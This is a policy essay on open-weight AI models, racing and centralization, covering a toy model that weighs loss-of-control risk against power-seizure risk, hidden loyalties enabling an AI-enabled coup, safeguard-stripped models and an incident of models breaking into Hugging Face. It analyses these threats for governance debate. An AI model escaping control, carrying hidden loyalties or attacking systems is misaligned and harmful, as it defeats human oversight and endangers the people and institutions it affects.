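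Published weights also help researchers outside the companies study misalignment. These researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, or deliberately train a flaw into it and see whether auditors notice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open-weight ones. This is a strong argument for publishing many models, but a much weaker one for publishing the most capable model at any given time, because researchers can learn a lot from a model that is a few months old, and a laboratory can let them study a newer one under supervision.

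### Slowing down together

Some researchers think that developers may have to slow down until safety research catches up. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison describes, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The argument against wide diffusion is that two or three companies might agree to slow down, but twenty could not, especially if some were in countries that distrust each other.

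Two companies may hold back from racing without a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each earn more by getting ahead. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Both race if the danger is low, and both hold back out of self-interest if it is high enough. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

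Their model has only two firms, so it does not show what happens with twenty firms. In Gan's model, which has several, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The capability lag can be used to estimate which developers would have to join a pause. If the leading closed developers stopped for a year and open-weight developers continued at their present speed, a six-month lag would mean that the open-weight developers caught up halfway through the year and could then move ahead. A pause therefore needs the agreement of every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause, which for a one-year pause today includes Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Catching up might take longer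 than the lag suggests, which would make a pause easier, because a developer that relies on distillation would have less to copy once the leaders stopped.

Having many developers makes voluntary restraint much harder, but it is less of an obstacle to regulation by law. Governments regulate thousands of banks, none of which had to agree with the others first. A rule on large training runs could work the same way, since inspectors can find data centres. It would have to apply in every country with enough chips, so the number of governments involved may matter more than the number of companies.

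### Dean Ball's claim that open weights slow the frontier

Open weights might slow progress even without an agreement. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. According to Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, he reasons that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. A company that spends billions on a model has little time to recover the money if anyone can download a similar one within months. Ball expected a world dominated by open weights to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

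Ball's employer sells closed models, but Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open ones. In an earlier interview with Interconnects, he guessed that growing political control over AI would in the long run be "probably profoundly good for open weight AI".

Stout replies that free substitutes do not necessarily deter investment. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and a large part of the cloud business on it. Free models are little threat to the companies that make the best models as long as customers keep paying for those, and if customers stop, the best models were not worth the price. The evidence so far goes against Ball's claim. Open-weight models spread quickly during 2026, while the largest companies went on investing hundreds of billions of dollars and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Investment might have grown even faster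 without open weights, but a large deterrent effect should have been easier to notice.

If Ball were right, people who fear misalignment would have a reason to welcome open weights. Gan's model gives them another. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger its research added, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals. A company that publishes weights may still keep its training methods secret, which falls far short of the disclosure his result requires.

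No one would control either kind of slowdown, and a government would have trouble stopping a dangerous open-weight model. Stout explains that an American trade blacklisting restricts exports to the listed company but does not stop anyone from downloading its model. He adds that export rules generally do not cover freely published software and that the main emergency powers law exempts informational materials. He concludes that governments should leave the weights alone and focus on the companies that provide access to models, since those companies can see how customers behave. That would help with hosted models but not with private copies. Open weights could therefore slow the arrival of new systems while making existing ones harder to govern.

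### One Western project or several

The opposite of decentralization would be to merge the West's leading AI projects or close all but one. Hadshar and Davidson examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their best guess was that merging would probably do more harm than good, but they stressed their uncertainty.

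Merging would end the race between American companies, but it might prompt China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulation could curb most of the harm from racing without a merger. Rivalry can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than their competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson worried more about power. A single project would have no competitor to expose its misconduct, would probably be close to the government, and would have little incentive to sell its best systems to others. It could more easily build hidden loyalties into its models, which could help someone carry out an AI-enabled coup. Checks and balances might prevent this, but Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enough power.

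A single project would give thieves fewer targets, but each theft would be worth more. Scher gave an example with made-up numbers. A spy agency might have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it divided its efforts among three projects with different defences, its chance against each might fall to 33%, but its chance of at least one theft would be 70%. Another commenter thought several projects would be only as secure as the weakest. One of the essay's authors replied that they expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects well.

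Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of "centralized". Scher argued that rules strict enough to stop a race would need a central authority to decide who may train which models, which he would call centralization. Davidson used the term to mean that only one project does the initial training of large models. His definition fits the fear of concentrated power better, because when several companies obey one regulator, none of them alone has an extremely powerful technology. Scher's fits the fear of misalignment better, because his concern is whether somebody can stop developers from training more models that might be misaligned.

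Another commenter doubted that a government project would be in safe hands, expecting President Trump to appoint someone who did not understand or care about the dangers. Others pointed to nuclear fusion, where they thought a centralized programme had spent decades on one type of reactor and neglected alternatives. Davidson acknowledged that people who want more time for safety research could welcome a slow project of that kind.

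In 2025, Davidson wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. *AI, Centralization, and the One Ring* likewise suggests that multiple projects could remove much of the concern about a single dominant one. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought studied a single project run jointly by several governments. Most of the series came from a line of work that Forethought does not currently plan to continue.

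The 2024 essay also describes a compromise in which one project would do the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep the number of dangerous training runs low and spread much of the power that comes from using the models. The project would still have the best model, so a great deal would depend on who enforced the sharing.

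### An illustrative model of two risks

A simple model can show why some people want one project and others want many. All its numbers are invented. Suppose there are n developers of equal strength, and each independently has a probability q of building a system that escapes control. If one such system is enough for disaster, the risk of loss of control is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose also that a lone developer would have a probability s of seizing power with its systems, and that rivals reduce this in proportion to their number, so that the risk is s/n. With q at 1% and s at 20%, the risks are:

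| Developers | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.0% | 19.2% |

In this example, five developers are safer than one or twenty. If each of n developers has a small chance q of losing control of its AI, the total loss-of-control risk is about nq. Adding the seizure risk, s/n, gives roughly nq + s/n. This sum is smallest when the risk added by one more developer, q, equals the resulting reduction in seizure risk, about s/n². The best number of developers is therefore close to √(s/q), which here is √20, or about 4.5.

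Other values of q and s give very different answers:

| q | s | Best number of developers | Sum at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 14 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 5 | 8.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 2 | 19.8% |
| 5% | 2% | 1 | 7.0% |

Someone who wants a single project and someone who wants a dozen could both accept the model and disagree only about q and s. Because of the square root, a moderate disagreement about s/q does not matter much. Someone who thinks the ratio is four times as large as another person does will want only about twice as many developers.

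Nobody has measured q or s. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports average estimates of an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-driven concentration of power and a 16.6% chance from competition between developers, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. The experts were judging the world as a whole and counted harms such as growing inequality, so their estimates cannot simply replace s and q.

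The two probabilities may also move in opposite directions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that good news about misalignment may be bad news about misuse, since a system that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator. If alignment is easy, q is low and s is high, which both favour more developers, while the reverse holds if alignment is hard. Optimists and pessimists about alignment will therefore disagree more about how many developers there should be than they would if they differed only on q.

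### What the model leaves out

The developers in the model are equal. If one of twenty were far ahead of the rest, the risk of a seizure might be almost as high as if it were alone, while the risk of loss of control would still come from all twenty. The model also keeps q fixed, although racing may raise it. If racing doubled each developer's q to 2%, the best number of developers would fall from five to three.

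Real failures would probably not be independent, because developers use similar methods and data. If every system shared the same flaws, either all would be misaligned or none would. Adding developers would then reduce the risk of a seizure, while the risk of loss of control stayed at 1%. If the systems shared the same flaws half the time and failed independently the other half, the best number of developers would be about seven.

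The model also leaves out Davidson's good apple, since it assumes that one misaligned system is enough for disaster. If aligned systems could sometimes contain a misaligned one, they would have to contain about half of all failures with two developers, 80% with five, and 95% with twenty for the risk of loss of control to be lower than with a single developer. That is more plausible for two developers than for twenty. Shared flaws would make containment harder, since they could leave every system misaligned at once, with no aligned system to contain the others.

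Scher's urn model counts developers, but publishing weights mostly adds holders of copies. Ten thousand people who download the same AI model all hold copies of one ball from the urn. If that model is aligned and they leave it alone, the copies do not add to the risk of misalignment. If it is misaligned, so are all the copies, and nobody can recall them. Users who train their copies further may change a model's aims as well as its abilities, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of models already in circulation were altered specifically to disable their safeguards.

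People with copies of a model can rival a would-be dictator only if they have enough chips to run many copies. Suppose five developers published their models, and this cut the risk of a seizure of power from 4% to 2%. Publishing would then be worthwhile if it raised the risk of loss of control by less than two percentage points. If most of the people who downloaded the models had no chips, the risk of a seizure would hardly fall, and even a small increase in the risk of loss of control would outweigh the benefit.

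## Who has taken which position since 2023

Most of the leading participants in the dispute took sides in 2023, when open-weight models were well behind the frontier and none could write a browser exploit. Some have held the same view since. The companies have changed their positions more, usually in ways that suited their business, though they have given other reasons.

### 2023: the quarrel over licences

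In March 2023 more than 1,000 experts, including the 2018 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research. In May, Fortune (2023) reported that Bengio considered technology companies' competition over AI "unhealthy" and saw a danger to democracy. Defenders of open models shared much of this distrust of the companies, but thought that restricting AI would make the companies stronger. At the end of May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology tend to come from the people who control it.

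Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, made a full case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed enforceable standards for developing the most capable models, with licences as one possibility. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Howard starts from a premise his opponents accept, that AI may become extremely powerful. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore limit the public to a restricted service, while the developer's staff still have the full model. The more powerful AI becomes, the harder everyone else will try to get the same access, by stealing the weights, spending about $100 million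 to train their own model, or getting into the companies and government departments that control it. Licensing would then have concentrated power without preventing proliferation, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He would instead regulate how AI is used. People who used a model to cause harm would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He would also secure equipment that AI could help someone misuse, such as benchtop DNA printers.

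Howard predicted the problem of two-tier access, which now exists for the models best at hacking. He was only partly right about its cause, because no licensing law forced Anthropic or OpenAI to introduce the two tiers.

Other parts of the essay have aged worse. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only when somebody uses them. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a law covering only products in use might well have missed them. He also expected limits on training compute to fail because volunteers could link their gaming computers, but nobody has since trained a frontier model that way. He argued for trusting the public because most people have good intentions. Most do, but in a field like biology a few people with bad intentions may be enough to cause serious harm.

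In September Widder, West and Whittaker objected from the left that openness alone would not loosen the large companies' hold on AI. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was much more confident in openness. On 29 October he wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. DailyAI reports his warning that if regulators destroyed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". The Decoder reports that he saw corporate control of AI as the real disaster and thought talk of doom helped the corporations' lobbyists.

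LeCun also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published at about the same time. It collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They included an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, the French and Taiwanese ministers for digital affairs, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI.

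That list was broad, but the signatories said they had "sometimes divergent" views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Someone could therefore have signed the statement in 2023 and opposed the release of GLM-5.3 three years later without contradicting themselves.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, took the other side in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some highly capable models might soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers should then not open-source them, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to share models that would keep some of the benefits. Howard and Seger were both considering what to do if AI turned out to be very dangerous. Seger thought a delay would improve safety, while Howard thought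 a temporary restriction would give a few companies power they would never hand back.

By December companies on both sides were lobbying regulators, as The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes.

### 2024: Hinton's comparison and a decision to wait

In 2023 Hinton said that people were more likely to exploit language models whose code was freely available, according to Tech Monitor. That November he mocked LeCun's position in a post on X, which Benzinga quoted in its title, *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. He returned to the comparison in Toronto on 9 February 2024, saying that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. Bad actors could then fine-tune the models for all sorts of purposes, he said (Balakrishnan and McIntyre 2024, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*).

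Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He thought there was too much money in AI for anyone to slow it down, so he instead urged regulators to stop companies from releasing large models openly. His position is a little awkward because some of the same commercial pressure leads companies to release their models. But rules on release would be easier to enforce than a pause, because a company can hide a training run but not a public release.

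The nuclear comparison fits in one respect, because nobody can take back a published model, but it is poor in most others. A nuclear weapon has no ordinary uses, whereas most people download a model to write software or summarise documents. The hard part of building a bomb is getting the fissile material. Buying a finished bomb would remove that obstacle, but someone who downloads a large model still has to find the chips to run it. The comparison was a great exaggeration when applied to the open models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues judged at about that time that such models added little to the risk of automated hacking.

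The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was meanwhile reviewing models with widely available weights on President Biden's orders. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House and Congress in a joint letter to "exercise great caution" over regulating the publication of open models, according to Mozilla (2024). In July, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. Skeptics replied that Meta had come late to AI and hoped to open up the field by giving away a powerful model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024).

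On 30 July, a week after Zuckerberg's essay, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the open-weight models then available. It recommended instead that the government collect evidence of their risks and benefits, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and restrict future models if the results warranted it. NTIA said there was not enough evidence about marginal risk to conclude that restrictions were justified, and that its recommendation kept the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights". The Open Technology Institute, a programme of the think tank New America, welcomed the approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

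NTIA's plan was sensible for the models of 2024 and gave each side something. Its weakness is that officials who learn a model is dangerous by studying it after publication can restrict only the next one. The plan also relied on the American government having authority over the developers, but Zhipu published GLM-5.3 from China.

### 2025: DeepSeek, and two companies changing places

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model close to OpenAI's best available model at mathematical and coding reasoning. American politicians had been able to treat open weights mostly as a choice for American companies, but now anyone who proposed restricting American releases had to explain why Chinese ones would not simply replace them. Within days, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but added that not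 all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

President Trump's July 2025 *AI Action Plan* called for leading open models "founded on American values" and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about much of AI policy, but both declined to restrict open weights and said they were good for the country. The Trump plan went further by presenting them as a way to compete with China.

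Meta and OpenAI then moved in opposite directions within a week. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its releases. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

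OpenAI gave up less than this suggests, because it released the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Meta's change is harder to interpret. Zuckerberg cited safety, perhaps sincerely. But Meta was also spending far more on AI than a year earlier, which made it more expensive to give its best model away. That would have been a reason for caution about releases whether or not Meta worried about safety.

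### July 2026: Kimi K3 and the companies' letter

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the announcement rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a ban on Chinese open models with a small group of advisers, both to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to protect the American lead. The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

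On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories say that open weights let companies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition at every layer of the industry, and give customers control over their data. They accept that developers cannot recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

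The letter asks the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and asks that the law deal separately with unlawful copying. It does not mention China, although those involved knew that Chinese models were the immediate subject.

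The statement defending open AI doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything, which helps explain how it attracted companies that keep their best models closed. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic had not signed by the end of July 2026. In 2023, LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying against open AI.

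Forlini doubts that principle explains the signatures. As OpenAI and Anthropic look for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, Nvidia may have more need of customers who run downloaded models. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, wants cheaper and more adaptable ones, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that everyone would welcome some "price pressure". OpenAI may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would next decide which American models could be sold. OpenAI had already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

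These explanations are plausible, but Forlini infers them from the companies' circumstances, and the companies gave other reasons. Not every signatory stood to gain in the same way. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had supported the 2023 statement, either directly or through staff who signed it, well before open weights threatened anyone's revenue.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios. Amodei answered on 27 July with a statement denying that he had ever sought a ban.

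In Anthropic's statement, he says his greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. His lesser fear is that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will be misaligned. He thinks open weights make these risks worse, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

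That is a good argument against using a ban to defend against criminals. It does not address the concern in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which House committees published in November, that ordinary American businesses would come to depend on Chinese developers. Whether businesses use the models matters a great deal for preventing that dependence.

Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He agrees with the companies' letter that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers control. He disputes that open weights favour defenders and that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, but mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company, that might make open-weight models safer.

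Critics could fairly reply that Anthropic would benefit from Amodei's proposals even without a ban on open weights. The companies that publish the best open weights are mostly Chinese, and less access to chips and distillation would slow them down whatever the law on weights. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, restricting chips and distillation would widen that gap, and Anthropic would face weaker competition from cheap models. But his stated reason, that chips decide which country leads in AI, would still apply if every Chinese model were closed, so the commercial benefit does not show that the reason is a pretext.

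### *Pacing the Frontier*

A day after Amodei's statement, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter on a different question, the speed of development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The signatories feared that competition would prevent anyone from slowing down as AI took over more of AI research. They asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," a more modest request than a pause.

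OpenAI had therefore signed the defence of open weights as a company, while its chief scientist signed the call for ways to control the pace of development. The two letters do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about publishing models and the other about how fast to build them. They would conflict in practice if governments ever used such controls, because a slowdown would have to include open-weight developers, and that rule may well count as a premature restriction under the companies' letter.

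### Washington after the letters

The ban the signatories feared had not appeared by November. Officials were instead considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. In late July the administration was close to finishing a framework, which Forlini describes as technically voluntary, for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September. The House committees later took the same position.

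Much of official Washington had thus settled on a position that NTIA did not consider in 2024. Officials now mainly ask whose open weights people should have, rather than whether people should have them at all. This suits American developers and leaves the risk of misuse largely unchanged, because a criminal can do as much with a capable American model as with a Chinese one.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect them to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the administration's ties to the industry. Of these, chip exports bear most directly on open weights. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records published in November 2026 show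 that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Members of both parties want to go further. An updated bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A controversy over Huang, who resigned in November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, has strengthened the campaign. Congress is closer to Amodei's position than to that of the company that led the July letter. Chip restrictions may affect the quality of the next Chinese open-weight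 models more than any rule about publishing them.

Democrats' plans for safety law are less settled. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill, to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits when AI systems help build new models. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The government could not use that authority effectively on an open-weight model that its developer had already published.

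### Positions and interests

| Actor | Stated view | Change since 2023 | Commercial or political interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Regulators should stop companies from opening up large models | None in his statements of 2023 and 2024 | No obvious one; he left Google in 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | Restricting open AI would hand control to a few companies | None in his statements of 2023 | Worked for Meta when it was publishing Llama |
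| Mozilla | Openness makes AI safer, and governments should be cautious | None; signed in 2023 and 2026 | Makes open-source software |
| Meta | Open weights are good for competition and safety | Promoted open source in 2024, became cautious in 2025, signed the letter in 2026 | Said in 2024 that it did not live by selling access to models |
| OpenAI | More models and wider access are good | Returned to open weights in 2025 and signed the letter in 2026 | Sells closed models and wants to avoid government control of releases |
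| Anthropic | No ban, but chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory tests | None, according to Amodei | Sells closed models and competes with cheap Chinese ones |
| Nvidia | Open models strengthen security and speed up innovation | None evident | Sells the chips that open models run on |
| US executive branch | Monitor open weights (Biden); encourage American ones (Trump) | Considered restricting Chinese models from July 2026 | Competition with China |

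Commercial interest is a weaker guide to positions than the table suggests. Nearly every company has an interest that fits its view, but companies with similar businesses disagree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all earn most of their AI model revenue by keeping their best models closed, and only Anthropic refused to sign.

### Left and right

Party politics predicts positions even less well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greatest current danger from open models is how the government might respond to them. It wants open models to remain available so that no authority can cut people off from information or services, and thinks policy should favour neither open nor closed models. It cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that open weights help defenders, but mistakenly attributes the attack to Claude rather than to OpenAI's models.

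Nvidia wants open models partly because they help it sell chips. Howard defends them because he distrusts elites who think the public too wicked to have powerful tools, and he compares keeping them open to the Enlightenment's decision to extend education and the vote. On the left, Truthout's writers value the independence that open weights can give some institutions, but reject the companies' letter. Its signatories include Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and 1789 Capital, an investment firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

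The people who want restrictions are just as mixed. The Cato Institute names Hillary Clinton among those who see open models as the greater risk. Republican members of Congress worry about Chinese open models. Senator Sanders, who strongly opposes corporate control of AI, wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The Trump administration has included both Sacks, who says that frontier AI is too powerful to centralize, and officials who considered banning the most capable open models available.

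These alliances in defence of open weights hold only while the question is whether to ban something. If Congress proposed to pay for an American open-weight model, Cato's principle that policy should not favour one type of model would count against the subsidy, Nvidia would gain from it, and Truthout would want to know who owned the model.

### Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety

Academics are also divided. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm from existing systems, such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers concentrate on the risks of increasingly capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, all from before mid-July 2025.

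An AI model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. More than 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field. Of the 163 that engaged more, 72 discussed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 rejected the other field's way of seeing the problem. A second AI model then sorted what these papers discussed into 15 themes.

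Openness and security was the only theme whose frequency differed significantly between the three groups of papers. No theme, including this one, differed significantly in frequency between ethics and safety, so the study does not show that openness divides the two fields. It suggests that ethicists and safety researchers who engage with each other's work raise openness and security about equally often, and that the theme comes up more in some kinds of engagement than in others.

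Even this is tentative, because with only 163 papers, a real difference between the fields could easily fail to reach significance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not compare the AI model's sorting into themes with an independent judgement. They checked the earlier scoring against their own, but they adjusted some of their judgements after reading the model's reasons, so the agreement they report is partly due to the model's influence.

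Across the whole collection, they found that ethics papers mostly discuss open-weight models as a question of liability and accountability, while safety papers mostly discuss them as a question of misuse. This difference in emphasis fits the public debate better. Some of the papers that engage with both fields weigh the two dangers together. One argues that open weights protect users when a company reverses its strategy, as Meta's users might have wanted in 2025. In another, written in 2019, four years before Howard and Hinton took their sides, Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya weighed the risk of malicious use against the risk of concentrated power when discussing how researchers should publish their work.

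## Arrangements meant to limit both dangers

Several proposals are meant to weaken a few companies' control over AI without making dangerous models available to everyone. They differ in which kind of corporate power they would reduce (market power, gatekeeping power or political domination) and which route of proliferation they would close (release, theft, distillation or independent development).

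A hypothetical case makes these arrangements easier to compare. An American company finishes a model called Heron on 1 January. Heron can find 1,000 serious, unknown flaws in common software and write exploits for many of them. No other model can do this yet, but a foreign developer will match it on 1 June and publish the weights of its own model. The five-month gap is within the range AISI measured for hacking in 2026. If the company published Heron on 1 January, hospitals and criminals would get it at the same time, and nobody outside the company would have had a say in the decision.

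### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose making a model's openness depend on the results of safety tests. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights.

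Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds because one company can now publish what another would withhold. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks and had few restrictions. They admit that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the example is better evidence that companies' practices differ than that one model is more dangerous than the other.

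They would have government safety institutes set the thresholds, since formal standards bodies such as ISO work too slowly. The choice of tests would matter a great deal. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and from RAND. Both found that AI could not yet automate making such weapons, but RAND, which looked mostly at general-purpose models, was much more worried than the Academies, which looked mostly at specialised design tools.

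Under this scheme, vetted security researchers could download Heron soon after 1 January, while everyone else would get either sandboxed access or no access. The company would lose some control over who gets access to the people who set thresholds and check credentials, but it would keep its market power because a business that needed the best model would still have only one seller.

The scheme prevents proliferation through public release but makes theft easier, because every approved download is another copy to steal. Meta's first Llama model leaked after Meta shared it only with approved researchers. If each of 500 institutions had a 0.5% chance of leaking Heron in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 92%. With 20 institutions, it would be just under 10%. The comparison with UK Biobank fails here because a leak of medical data harms the people it describes, while a single leaked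 copy of Heron makes the model available to everybody. Sandboxes avoid this problem and are probably the better part of the proposal.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu and Concordia AI published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights in full |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, or only to approved users |
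| Red | Suspends the release until it has assessed the model again |

To choose a zone, the developer weighs where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what harm it makes possible, and how well society could withstand that harm. The developer has to consider what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model with further training. An ordinary criminal would not need to do that training, because a professional team could strip the safeguards and republish the result.

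According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from further training. That training raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with enough chips and skill could in principle have made a similar improvement. Tests of GLM-5.2 as Zhipu released it would not have shown how much further training could improve it.

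The company itself would place Heron in the yellow or red zone, with an outside audit if Heron was ahead of every closed model. Including society's resilience makes sense in principle but is hard to apply. Heron could be tolerable only in countries that repair their software quickly, but published weights would reach other countries too. A cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared country, so few frontier models would qualify for the green zone.

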